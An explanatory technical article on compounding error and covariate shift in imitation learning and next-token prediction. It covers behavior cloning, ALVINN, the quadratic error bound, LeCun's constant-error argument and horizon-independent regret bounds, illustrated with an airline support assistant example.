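# Compounding error and covariate shift in sequential imitation: why quality falls as a dialogue or episode proceeds

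## How a model learns to act from recorded expert sequences

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task from recordings of a person or program doing it. The recordings may show a person driving a car, a planning program playing a video game, or a support agent answering customers. Engineers use it when good behavior is easier to demonstrate than to write rules for. Roboticists have used it since the 1980s, and the training of every large language model begins with a form of it.

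A well-known weakness of this method is that the recordings contain only situations the expert encountered. When the model acts by itself, its own actions can lead to situations the expert never reached, where its training gives little guidance. A mistake can put the model in an unfamiliar situation, which makes another mistake more likely, so quality may fall over a long drive or conversation.

### States, actions and policies

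For a car that steers itself along a road, the *state* at each moment is all the information available to the driver, here the current camera image. The driver picks an *action*, here a steering direction. The car moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It may name one action or give probabilities over several, and π(a | s) usually denotes the probability of action a in state s. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in the sequence. At 25 images a second, a one-minute drive has a horizon of 1,500. A *rollout* is the sequence of states and actions that results when the trained policy does the driving.

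A conversation can be described in the same terms. Suppose an airline trains a support assistant, and a customer writes to move a Friday flight to Sunday. The state is that message and the action is the assistant's reply. When the customer answers, the new state is the whole transcript so far, including the assistant's first reply. If each reply is one action, the horizon is the number of turns. Each token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes can also count as an action. The two descriptions agree. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Within a reply, the next state is the old text plus one token. Between replies, the next state also depends on what the customer writes, which the assistant can influence but not choose.

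### Behavior cloning and next-token prediction

The simplest way to learn a policy from recordings is *behavior cloning*. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes recording the expert's sequences, splitting them into pairs of a state and the action the expert took there, shuffling the pairs, and training a network to produce the action from the state. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the training loss can be the squared distance between the network's angle and the expert's. For a choice from a list, the loss is −ln π(a | s), which is zero when the policy π puts all its probability on the expert's action a in state s, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

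This training method doesn't use the order of the frames. After the shuffle, a frame from the second minute of a drive and a frame from the ninth are two separate labeled pictures, and the network learns from them as it would learn to tell cats from dogs. The word "expert" refers only to the source of the recordings. Human drivers overshoot turns and hesitate, as Santana points out, and a faithful clone will do the same.

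Next-token prediction, the basic training method of language models, is the same procedure. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the text. If the human agent's reply begins with "Your flight is", and the model gives those three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each based on the text before it, the losses are about 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11. They add up to 1.02, which equals −ln 0.36, where 0.36 is the product of the three probabilities. So lowering the loss token by token raises the probability of the expert's whole sequence. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a special case of behavior cloning, which lets them apply results about robots to text and vice versa.

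Fine-tuning a model on dialogues changes the data but not the training procedure. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) states that supervised fine-tuning "is no different from pre-training". A transcript with ten agent replies gives ten training examples, each consisting of one reply and, as the state, everything before it. Developers commonly compute the loss only on the reply and use the rest as context. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes this arrangement for a model that operates apps through their screens. Each training example is one step of a longer session, and the loss excludes the context, which consists of the instruction, the recent history and the current screen.

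### Teacher forcing

In the airline's transcripts, the second reply follows the first reply that the human agent wrote, not the one the model would have written. The same holds for single tokens. If the model puts most of its probability on "Saturday" where the agent wrote "Sunday", the loss penalizes it, but the history for the next position still contains "Sunday". Giving the model the correct history at each position, whatever its own output would have been, is called *teacher forcing*. Researchers usually credit the method to *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989), though *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pearlmutter, 1988) already mentions it by name.

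Training on recorded expert sequences has practical advantages. All the inputs exist before training starts, so modern networks can process every position of a text at once. A half-trained model also does not have to learn from its own incoherent output.

In training the model continues the expert's text, but in use it draws a token, adds it to the text, and takes the result as its next input. Studies of text generation call this mismatch *exposure bias*. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue for strictly distinguishing failures in training from failures in use, because either can occur without the other. Their example of a failure in training is a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central node, only one reaches the goal, and the model must list the nodes from center to goal. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct previous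 node, so after the first step it only needs to look up the one edge that leads on. The hard part is choosing the right path at the start, and the training signal for that choice is too weak for the model to learn it. The Transformer and Mamba models they tested both failed on new puzzles of the same kind they had trained on. This failure can occur without any drift into unfamiliar situations, and correcting the model's later mistakes would not fix it.

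Critics of language models often point out that if every token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, a little over 0.86. The figure is right, but it assumes that the error rate stays at 1%, so the expected number of wrong tokens is only two. It also counts any departure from a single correct answer as a failure, which suits a proof or a bank transfer better than a chat. The further worry in imitation learning is that the error rate itself may rise after the first wrong token.

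### Where the independence assumption fails

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the training examples are independent draws from some distribution and that the inputs in use will come from the same distribution. Under this assumption, error on held-out examples (ones set aside during training) can be used to estimate error in use. For example, if a photo classifier mislabels a cat, its mistake doesn't change the next photo it receives.

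Learning from sequences breaks the assumption of independent, identically distributed examples in two ways. First, neighboring steps resemble each other, so 1,500 frames from one minute of straight road carry far less information than 1,500 frames from all over the country. Shuffling the data and collecting it more widely largely solve this problem. Second, the learner's own predictions affect the inputs it receives later, which shuffling and wider collection do not address. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) centers its analysis on this second problem.

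D(s) is how often state s turns up when the expert acts, averaged over the T steps, and D′(s) is how often it turns up when the model acts. Behavior cloning minimizes the average error under D, but the user experiences the average error under D′. Because D′ depends on the model as well as on the road or the customer, nobody can write it down in advance, and the only way to learn about it is to let the model act and watch.

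A steering network's error on held-out expert images can be much lower than its error when it drives. Suppose, for illustration, that the network errs on 1% of images taken near the middle of the lane and 30% of images taken a meter off. The expert is a meter off only one time in a thousand, so the network's error on held-out expert images is about 1.03%. If the network's own driving puts the car a meter off 20% of the time, its error in use is 6.8%. Only the mix of images has changed, while the network and the correct steering for each image are the same.

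*Covariate shift* is a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use, while the right answer for each input stays the same. Here D changes to D′, but the expert would still do the same thing in any given state. A change in the airline's rebooking rules after the transcripts were made would be a different problem, because it would make the old replies wrong.

Statisticians knew covariate shift from settings such as sample surveys, where the people who answer differ from the population. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* corrects for this by weighting each observation by how common its kind is in the population relative to the sample. In the notation above, the weight would be D′(s)/D(s). This is hard to apply to imitation because D′ depends on the policy that the weights are supposed to help train, and D(s) is zero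 where the expert never went, so there are no observations there to weight.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls covariate shift *feedback-driven* when the model's own actions cause it. In the paper's braking example, a network receives its previous action as an input. A human driver who was braking a moment ago is almost always still braking now, so the network can predict the expert very well on held-out recordings by repeating that action. On the road, if the network brakes once by mistake, that action becomes its next input and it keeps braking. It fails because previous braking no longer reliably comes with a reason to brake, as it did in the expert's data.

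*Compounding error* is easy to confuse with covariate shift. It is growth in total error because earlier mistakes make later ones more likely or more harmful, whereas covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone. If a model lands in a strange state and still acts correctly there, the inputs have shifted but no error has compounded. Errors can also compound while their rate stays constant. A small steering error is harmless in mid-lane, but the same error puts a wheel on the curb if earlier errors have already moved the car to the edge. Ross and colleagues show that the total number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps in the worst case, but many tasks stay far below that bound.

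Length alone can also lower quality. A model's thirtieth reply may be worse than its third because there is more text to search through, even if a human expert wrote all the replies in between. One can test this by giving the model two histories of the same length and content, one from an expert and one containing its own earlier replies. If quality is equally low after both, the model's mistakes are not the cause. A transcript longer than any in the training data is also, strictly speaking, a shifted input, but the model's errors did not cause that shift, so removing them would not undo it.

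### ALVINN and the missing examples

Engineers ran into the problem very early with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version on 1,200 artificial road images rather than on human driving. The image generator had nearly 200 adjustable parameters, including the vehicle's position relative to the middle of the road, so the data included off-center views from the start. The network drove a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

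Pomerleau planned next to train the network on live camera images while a person drove. In the same report, he warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. The network would also need to learn how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake, which a competent driver rarely demonstrates.

The solution was to create the missing examples with software. In Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), the software shifts each camera image sideways in steps of 25 centimeters, seven to the left and seven to the right, so that the van appears up to 1.75 meters out of place. Each of the 14 new images needs its own correct steering direction, since the driver's actual one would keep the van off-center. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), which describes a variant that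 also rotates the images by up to six degrees, explains the calculation. The software finds the point on the road ahead that the driver was steering toward, then works out the direction that would bring the displaced van to that point.

The similarity between neighboring frames also caused problems for ALVINN. After a long straight stretch, the network would "forget" curves and learn to go straight ahead. Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 road scenes and replaced only 15 at a time, so that older and more varied scenes stayed in training. With both measures, about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour was enough to train the network, which then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

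Spencer and colleagues credit Pomerleau with first observing feedback-driven covariate shift, though "observing" may be a little generous. The 1989 report raised the matter before any live training, and the later papers describe it as a potential problem. Neither of those papers compares the network with one trained without the shifted images. ALVINN is evidence that someone foresaw the difficulty and found a workable answer, but not of how badly the van would have driven without those images.

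Some of ALVINN's driving errors came from covariate shifts that its own steering had not caused. On a dirt road with a ditch along the right side, the network came to rely on the ditch, and it swerved from side to side when it drove back the other way with the ditch now on its left. Passing cars, which were rare in a four-minute training run, also led to erratic driving until Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, added modeled examples of such rare events to the training data. A network trained that way on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles.

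Sideways shifting worked because geometry determined the right answer for every displaced image. With text, no formula turns a good transcript into the best reply to a customer whom the assistant has just booked onto the wrong flight, so someone has to write that reply or the model has to find it by trial. Developers collect such material. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* lists corrected actions among its four kinds of training data, so that the model can recover from erroneous states. In DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, the expert labels the states that the learner itself reaches.

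It is less clear how often a model needs this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, says that imitation does not teach a model what to do when a situation matches none of its examples. That is too strong if taken literally, since ALVINN drove on stretches of road it had never encountered, in weather it had not trained in. A trained network acts well in some unfamiliar states and badly in others, and some states lead back to familiar ones while others lead further away. Two policies with the same 1% error on the expert's recordings can therefore end up in very different states after a thousand steps.

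## How one mistake leads to more

In the worst case, total mistakes grow with the square of the horizon. Ross and Bagnell proved this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), and their proof shows how a single mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. J(π*) is the expert's expected total penalty over T steps, and J(π) is the learner's. The error rate ε, which a held-out test estimates, is the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits.

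Let εₜ be the error rate at step t alone, so that ε is the average of ε₁ to ε_T. Until its first mistake, the learner has done what the expert would have done, so it is in states the expert visits and the held-out error rate still applies. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.

After that mistake, ε gives no information, because the learner may be somewhere the expert never went. The proof assumes the worst, which is a cost of 1 at every step from t to the end, or T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all the places where the first mistake could fall gives

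extra cost ≤ T·ε₁ + (T − 1)·ε₂ + … + 1·ε_T.

Each multiplier in this sum is at most T, and the εₜ add up to Tε, so the whole sum is at most T × Tε = T²ε. Therefore J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

If a mistake affected only its own step and not the later inputs, as in ordinary supervised learning, the extra cost would be at most Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this linear bound is 0.1, while the quadratic bound, T²ε, is 10. Doubling T doubles the linear bound and quadruples the quadratic one.

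The bound is loose because it counts every mistake as if it came at step 1. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the sum above is εT(T + 1)/2, which is about half as large but still quadratic in T. The bound is also uninformative once εT exceeds 1, since the total loss over T steps can't be more than T. With a 1% error rate, that happens past 100 steps.

The figure of order T²ε mistakes is also only a worst case. It is the best guarantee anyone can give knowing only ε and T, and a particular policy may do much better. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) is therefore too pessimistic in calling it "the best we can hope for".

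In Bagnell's example, a simple linear model learned to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a person's driving. A linear model was adequate for the task, and this one had not merely memorized the recordings, since its error on held-out images was close to its training error. It still failed three or four times per lap, and more recordings of the same kind did not fix the problem.

### An example that reaches the bound

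Ross and Bagnell also built a small example to show that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. The learner's total cost in it, as Ross and colleagues report, is (1 − εT)·J(π*) + T²ε. Three states are enough for such an example, according to Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

This cost arises in an example with three states: a fork in the road, a good road and a bad road. The expert always takes the good road and stays on it. The learner makes no mistakes on the good road, but at the fork it takes the bad road with probability εT. The fork is one of the expert's T steps, so the learner's average error on expert states is εT divided by T, which is ε. If the learner takes the bad road, its cost is 1 at every step, or T in total. Otherwise its cost equals the expert's. Weighting these two totals by their probabilities and adding them gives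 the formula.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner would have 99.9% accuracy on a held-out test but takes the wrong turn one time in ten. If the expert's cost is zero, the learner's expected cost is 10, exactly T²ε.

The example is contrived, since all the error occurs at the step where it does the most damage. But an average over steps doesn't show where the errors fall. An airline assistant that books the wrong flight in its first reply can have the same ε as one that misspells the customer's name in its last.

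### When no mistake is ever undone

In a case where the risk is spread evenly, a learner that is still on track has a 1% chance of slipping at each step. Once it slips, that step and all later ones are wrong. The chance of still being on track after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, so the expected number of wrong steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ over all T steps, which equals T − 99 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ).

| Steps (T) | Wrong steps if no mistake is undone | Wrong steps if errors are independent |
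|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the number of wrong steps by almost four, as quadratic growth would. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by only about 24, whereas quadratic growth would multiply it by 100. By 1,000 steps, nearly every run has gone wrong, so each further step adds about one wrong step. Growth is therefore close to quadratic only while most runs have not yet gone wrong, which here means well under 100 steps.

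T can be shorter than the full task. Bagnell suggests reading it as the time over which one mistake can keep doing damage. The game car failed several times per lap, so no single failure ruined the rest of the drive. Xu, Li and Yu (2019) derive a similar bound in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* for tasks with no fixed end, where each step counts slightly less than the one before. If each step counts 99% as much as the previous one, the bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 steps.

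### The constant-error argument

Critics of language models use a simpler argument that assumes a fixed chance of error at each token, as in the earlier 200-token example. Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called models that write one token after another "doomed". LeCun pictures the correct answers as a small tree inside the much larger tree of all possible token sequences. Each new token has probability e of leaving the small tree, so an answer of T tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ᵀ. LeCun writes on the slide that the problem is not fixable "without a major redesign".

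If each step succeeds with probability p = 1 − e, where e is the error rate per step, the chance of success falls to 50% after ln 0.5 / ln p steps. This is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. For small error rates, the length is about 0.69 / e, so halving the error rate roughly doubles it.

The same formula also gives grounds for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy per step produce large gains in length. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the 50% length from about 7 steps to 69. Raising it again to 0.999 is a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, which would look like stagnation on a single-step test, but it adds more than 600 steps.

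LeCun's pᵀ is the chance that a run contains no fatal error, while Ross and Bagnell's T²ε is an upper bound on the total cost, including the cost of everything that happens after an error. In the table above, the chance of a flawless run at T = 100 is 37%, and the expected number of wrong steps also happens to be 37. If the model could repair its mistakes, the expected number of wrong steps would fall, but the chance of a flawless run would stay the same.

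Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says the formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error is ever repaired. As Miranda says, the algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether real systems meet these assumptions.

The error rate per token is probably not constant in ordinary text. Let eₜ be the chance that token t leaves the set of correct answers, given that the text was still inside it. The chance of a correct answer is then exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − e_T), whether or not the errors are independent. This product decays exponentially with T if every eₜ has the same value. But in "Your flight is now on Sunday", the reply is much more likely to go wrong at "Sunday" than at "is". Adding two polite sentences makes a reply longer with very little extra risk, whereas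 each extra flight time adds a real risk of error.

Another version of the Harvard slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, gives the formula with a condition the Harvard slide omits, "assuming independence of errors". Errors are not independent if they cluster in hard conversations. Suppose half of the airline's requests are so easy that the assistant never errs, and the other half carry a 2% risk of error per step. The average risk is 1%, so the formula gives 37% flawless runs at 100 steps and almost none at 1,000. The true figures are 57% and 50%, because the easy half never fails.

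Errors can also depend on earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues found that the accuracy of some language models fell further when their earlier mistakes were in the context. This effect can add many mistakes to a run, but it can't change the chance of a flawless run, because a flawless run contains no earlier mistakes. A drop in accuracy caused only by the length of the text does lower that chance.

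The assumption that errors are never repaired draws the most objections. A commenter in the forum thread *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it. In that case, the probability of error rises and then falls, so it does not simply accumulate with length.

LeCun's definition could allow for slips that are later corrected. If an answer that contains a slip and its correction counts as correct, then the slip doesn't take the answer outside the set of correct answers, and e is the rate of fatal errors only. The formula still holds, but e can't be measured by counting visible slips. A slip in 1% of steps doesn't imply that half of all runs fail by step 69, because that 1% may include slips that are later corrected.

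An outside check can greatly lower the fatal rate. Miranda's example is Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, so that the system can discard an invalid step and try again. Suppose each attempt at a step fails 1% of the time, the checker catches every failure, and the system gets one retry. If the two attempts fail independently, both fail only once in 10,000 steps, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to about 6,900. A retry helps less if the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and it can't undo an action that has already taken effect, such as the airline's assistant charging the customer's card.

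Miranda proposes testing whether pᵀ or a model that allows recovery better fits real success rates as the output gets longer. The post has no results yet.

### Recoverability

The damage one mistake does depends partly on *recoverability*, which is how well an expert could limit the harm by taking over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over in this way, so a small u means that mistakes are easy to recover from.

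If the assistant books Saturday instead of Sunday and a human agent takes over, the agent may need only one more turn to fix it, so u is small. If someone else took the last Sunday seat because of the mistake, even the best agent can't get it back, and u may be as large as the number of turns left.

Ross and colleagues use u to prove a second bound, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′. It uses a different error rate, ε′, measured on the states the learner itself reaches.

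In the proof, the expert replaces the learner one step at a time, starting from the last step. A run in which the learner takes all T steps is first compared with one in which the expert takes the last step. The two runs differ in a single action, so their expected costs differ by at most u times the chance that the learner errs there. The expert then takes the last two steps, then the last three, and so on. After T such changes the expert takes every step, and the differences add up to at most uTε′.

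If we count only how often the learner disagrees with the expert, u is at most 1 and the total is exactly Tε′. This total can still grow quadratically with T, because the gap between ε and ε′ can grow with T. Suppose the bad road in the earlier example has an exit at every step, which the expert would take at once. The learner has no recordings from that road, so it drives past every exit. Its error rate is 0.1% on the expert's states and 10% on its own, and it still makes 10 mistakes per 100 steps on average.

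A learner may therefore fail to recover from mistakes even when the task makes recovery easy. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that even when the expert can always recover with little loss, a learner with only recordings can fall short of the expert by an amount that grows with T² in the worst case. If the learner can query the expert, as in DAgger, linear growth is possible. The worst case allows the right action in a state to change from step to step. Foster and colleagues show that training with the logarithmic loss can avoid quadratic growth when the same rule applies at every step.

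The gap between the two error rates is also limited if the expert's recordings cover every state the learner will visit. Spencer and colleagues assume that the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Then ε′ is at most Cε, and the extra cost is at most TCuε. In the earlier lane-keeping example, C is 200, because the network was a meter off 200 times as often as the expert. Its error rate rose less than sevenfold, so this limit can also be very loose.

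### Slips and recoveries

We can model the effect of recovery over time with two states, on track and off track. At each step, an on-track run slips off track with probability ε, and an off-track run returns with probability r. Here r applies when the learner continues, with any help from the customer or the road, whereas u describes what happens when the expert takes over.

If xₜ is the share of runs off track after t steps, then the next share is xₜ + ε(1 − xₜ) − r·xₜ. The share stops changing when slips and returns balance, at ε/(ε + r). Each step closes a fraction ε + r of the remaining distance to that ceiling. Starting with every run on track,

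xₜ = ε/(ε + r) × (1 − (1 − ε − r)ᵗ).

With a 2% slip rate and no recovery (r = 0), 33% of runs are off track after 20 steps, and the share keeps rising toward 100%. With r = 0.1, the share is 15% after 20 steps and never passes 17%. This recovery rate is low, since an assistant that has misunderstood the customer would stay confused for ten turns on average. Still, over 100 steps it cuts the expected number of wrong steps from about 57 to about 15. If each slip affected only its own step, the expected number would be 2.

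After five steps, 9.6% of conversations are off track without recovery and 7.9% with it. The difference is small enough that detecting it from short conversations alone would take many of them.

An older example by Matti Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite as another case of quadratic growth, fits the same model with r equal to ε. The example works like a switch that should stay put but flips at every slip, so a second slip undoes the first. With ε = 0.01, the switch is in the wrong position for about 29 of the first 100 steps, compared with 37 when nothing undoes a slip. In the long run, the switch is wrong half the time.

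In all these cases the slip rate stays constant. Suppose instead that a model starts with a 2% error rate, and that each mistake directly affects only its own step but adds five percentage points to the error rate at all later steps. The expected error rate then grows by about 5% of its current value per step, like compound interest.

| Expected share of wrong steps | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 40 |
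|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips with no recovery (r = 0) | 2% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| Slips with recovery (r = 0.1) | 2% | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| Each mistake raises the error rate | 2% | 3% | 5% | 13% |

Without recovery, quality falls by nearly two points per step at first, and more slowly once fewer runs are left to go wrong. With recovery, it falls and then levels off. When mistakes raise the error rate, the decline is barely noticeable for ten steps and then speeds up until the error rate nears 100%. At step 40, this last model still has the lowest error rate of the three, but it is the only one in which the decline is speeding up.

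The two-state model can't produce that acceleration when the slip and recovery rates add up to less than 1, as they do here, because each step adds less to the share off track than the step before. If measured quality falls faster and faster, the rates must be changing, either because mistakes lead to more mistakes or because something else, such as the length of the text, makes each later step harder.

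## When longer sequences cost more, and when they do not

The quadratic bound, T²ε, treats the error rate ε as given. It doesn't show how small training can make ε, or whether longer recordings help by providing more steps to learn from. Foster and colleagues instead analyze error in terms of the number of recordings. They prove that, with the same number of recordings, a learner trained with the logarithmic loss can match the expert as closely over ten thousand steps as over ten, provided that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, the model applies the same rule at every step, and the total possible reward is no larger for a long run than for a short one. When one of these conditions fails, the gap between learner and expert can grow with length.

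### A bound without the horizon

Training picks one policy from a *policy class*, Π, which contains every policy the model can represent, and |Π| is the number of policies in it. A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, but similar bounds hold if one counts only those that differ noticeably. The problem is *realizable* if the class contains the expert's policy and *misspecified* if it doesn't.

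The learner trains on n recorded runs of T steps each. The total cost of a run lies between 0 and R, and δ is a small chance that the recordings happen to be too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold. Suppose the problem is realizable and the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

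The left side is the *regret*, the learner's extra cost. With a million policies and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 17.5, so 14,000 recordings keep the regret to 1% of R.

T does not appear on the right side of the bound, but R can depend on T. If a conversation ends in a single success or failure, R is 1 at any length, and the assistant fails in at most one more conversation per hundred than the expert. If every step can cost up to 1, then R equals T, and the bound is 1 at 100 steps and 10 at 1,000. The bound then grows linearly with T, whereas the older analysis gave quadratic growth.

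### Why the first disagreement is enough

The proof avoids covariate shift by using only the first disagreement. Suppose the airline's assistant and its human agent each handle the same customer, who responds to identical replies in identical ways. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, the two conversations are identical until the assistant and the agent first disagree. The first disagreement therefore comes at the same turn whichever of them is talking to the customer, and the chance q that they disagree at any point in the conversation is also the same. So we can measure q on the human agent's recorded conversations, where there is no covariate shift.

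The total cost of a conversation is the same under both policies if the assistant never disagrees with the expert, and at most R higher otherwise. If a disagreement occurs with probability at most q, the regret is therefore at most Rq, however badly the assistant behaves afterwards.

It remains to show that training makes q small. The simplest case is a class of deterministic policies, from which training picks one that agrees with every recorded action. A policy that departs from the expert in a share q of all runs agrees with all n recordings with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). There are |Π| policies, so the chance that any policy this bad passes the test is at most |Π|e^(−qn). Setting this equal to δ gives

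q = ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, q is about 0.17%. The length of the recordings does not affect q, because each recording is a single test of a whole run.

Neural networks give probabilities instead of single actions, so the general proof needs a way to compare two distributions over whole runs. It uses the squared *Hellinger distance*,

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

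where x ranges over all possible runs, and P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of x under the two policies. D² is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no run in common. If the expert always writes one particular reply and the learner writes it 90% of the time, D² is (1 − √0.9)² + 0.1, or 0.103, which is close to the learner's 10% chance of writing something else.

Minimizing the logarithmic loss means choosing the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. For realizable problems, standard results for this method give D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Foster and colleagues show that q is at most 4D², and multiplying this 4 by the 2 in the previous inequality gives the 8 in their bound.

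Counting wrong actions would work as well as the logarithmic loss if the policies were deterministic and training reached zero errors. If a few errors remain, the error count can again allow a regret T times as large, because those errors may all fall at the worst step. With the logarithmic loss, regret grows only with the excess loss per run. But that excess is summed over steps, so 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over a thousand tokens, which is enough to make the guarantee useless.

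### How this fits with the quadratic bound

The quadratic bound still holds, and the fork-in-the-road example still attains it. Two policies show how both results can be true. Each departs from the expert in one run out of 1,000, with T = 100 and costs of up to 1 per step. The first errs only once in such a run, at the fork, so its error rate on the expert's states is one in 100,000. The second errs at all 100 steps of a rare kind of run, so its error rate is one in 1,000. Both have a regret of at most 0.1, but the quadratic bound is 0.1 for the first policy and 10 for the second.

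Older analyses multiplied an error rate that is realistic for the policy that errs throughout the episode by the damage that only the policy that errs at the fork suffers. No single policy in this setting has both the error rate and the damage. Training would also quickly rule out the earlier learner, which took the wrong road one time in ten despite 99.9% accuracy. Every recording passes the fork once, so with a million candidate policies, about 170 recordings are enough to rule that learner out at δ = 0.05.

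### One rule for all steps

The new bound is also consistent with the quadratic worst case of Rajaraman and colleagues, because |Π| is far larger when each step can have its own rule. Suppose a task has 100 states and two actions. If one rule applies at every step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and ln|Π| is 69. If the right action in a state can change from step to step, and there are 50 steps, there are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ policies, and ln|Π| is 3,466. In the second case ln|Π| grows in proportion to T, because the learner must learn a separate rule for each step.

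Using the same parameters at every step is *parameter sharing*. Combined with the size of the stakes, it determines how the bound on regret grows for a deterministic expert:

| | Stakes of a run stay fixed | Each step can cost up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One rule shared by all steps | No growth with T | Linear |
| A separate rule for each step | Linear | Quadratic |

Transformers apply the same weights at every position, and Foster and colleagues note that nearly all practical imitation learning shares parameters in this way. Even with sharing, ln|Π| may still grow with sequence length, since a longer task may need a more complicated rule.

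The linear growth in the table's upper right corner is unavoidable. A kind of run that occurs with probability 1/n is missing from n recordings about 37% of the time, and a learner that guesses wrong there may lose 1 at every step, or T in total. Weighted by the run's probability, that loss gives regret on the order of T/n. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of this size for a class of only two policies. The bound holds even for methods that can query the expert during training, so such interaction can't improve the worst case when all steps share one rule, though it can help when each step has its own.

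### Experts who vary

A human agent might answer the same message differently on different days. The learner has to match such an expert's probabilities, because an answer that differs from the expert's may not be a mistake, and this takes more data. Suppose the agent opens every conversation by choosing with equal probability between two approaches, one that costs nothing and one that costs T in total. The learner's estimate of that probability from n recordings is typically off by 0.5/√n, which moves the expected cost up or down by 0.5T/√n. Bringing this down to 1 takes 2,500 recordings at T = 100 and 10,000 at T = 200.

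For experts of this kind, Foster and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

√(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + R ln(n) ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices matter. It is the average squared change that each step's choice makes to the expected final cost, summed over the run. If the only random choice is between "Certainly" and "Of course", σ² is zero because the choice doesn't affect the cost. σ² is at most R², so the bound still does not depend explicitly on T when the stakes are fixed.

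When every step can have a cost of up to 1, the number of recordings needed can grow with T², as in the coin-flip example, and no method avoids this in the worst case. The number grows in proportion to T if no single choice changes the expected final cost by more than a fixed amount. This condition is a stricter form of recoverability because it also limits choices that turn out better than the expert's average.

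### What happened in experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the theory with neural networks as experts. Each imitator had the same architecture as its expert but started with new random weights, so some setting of its weights was certain to match the expert. They also scaled the scores so that the expert's total was about 1 at every horizon, which kept the total at stake from growing with episode length.

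With the number of recordings held fixed, regret in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk on two legs, was about the same at every horizon from 50 to 500 steps. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, regret was lower for longer runs. The researchers suggest that this is because longer runs contain more data. For example, 100 runs of 500 steps hold ten times as many examples as 100 runs of 50. Both tasks call for the same kind of decision repeatedly, which makes them favorable cases.

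In the text experiment, however, regret rose with length. A small GPT-2-style transformer learned to complete sequences of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and a second transformer learned from its output. Regret rose even though each completion scored 1 if valid and 0 if not, and each transformer used the same weights at every position. It also rose slightly with length in a simple game in which a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles.

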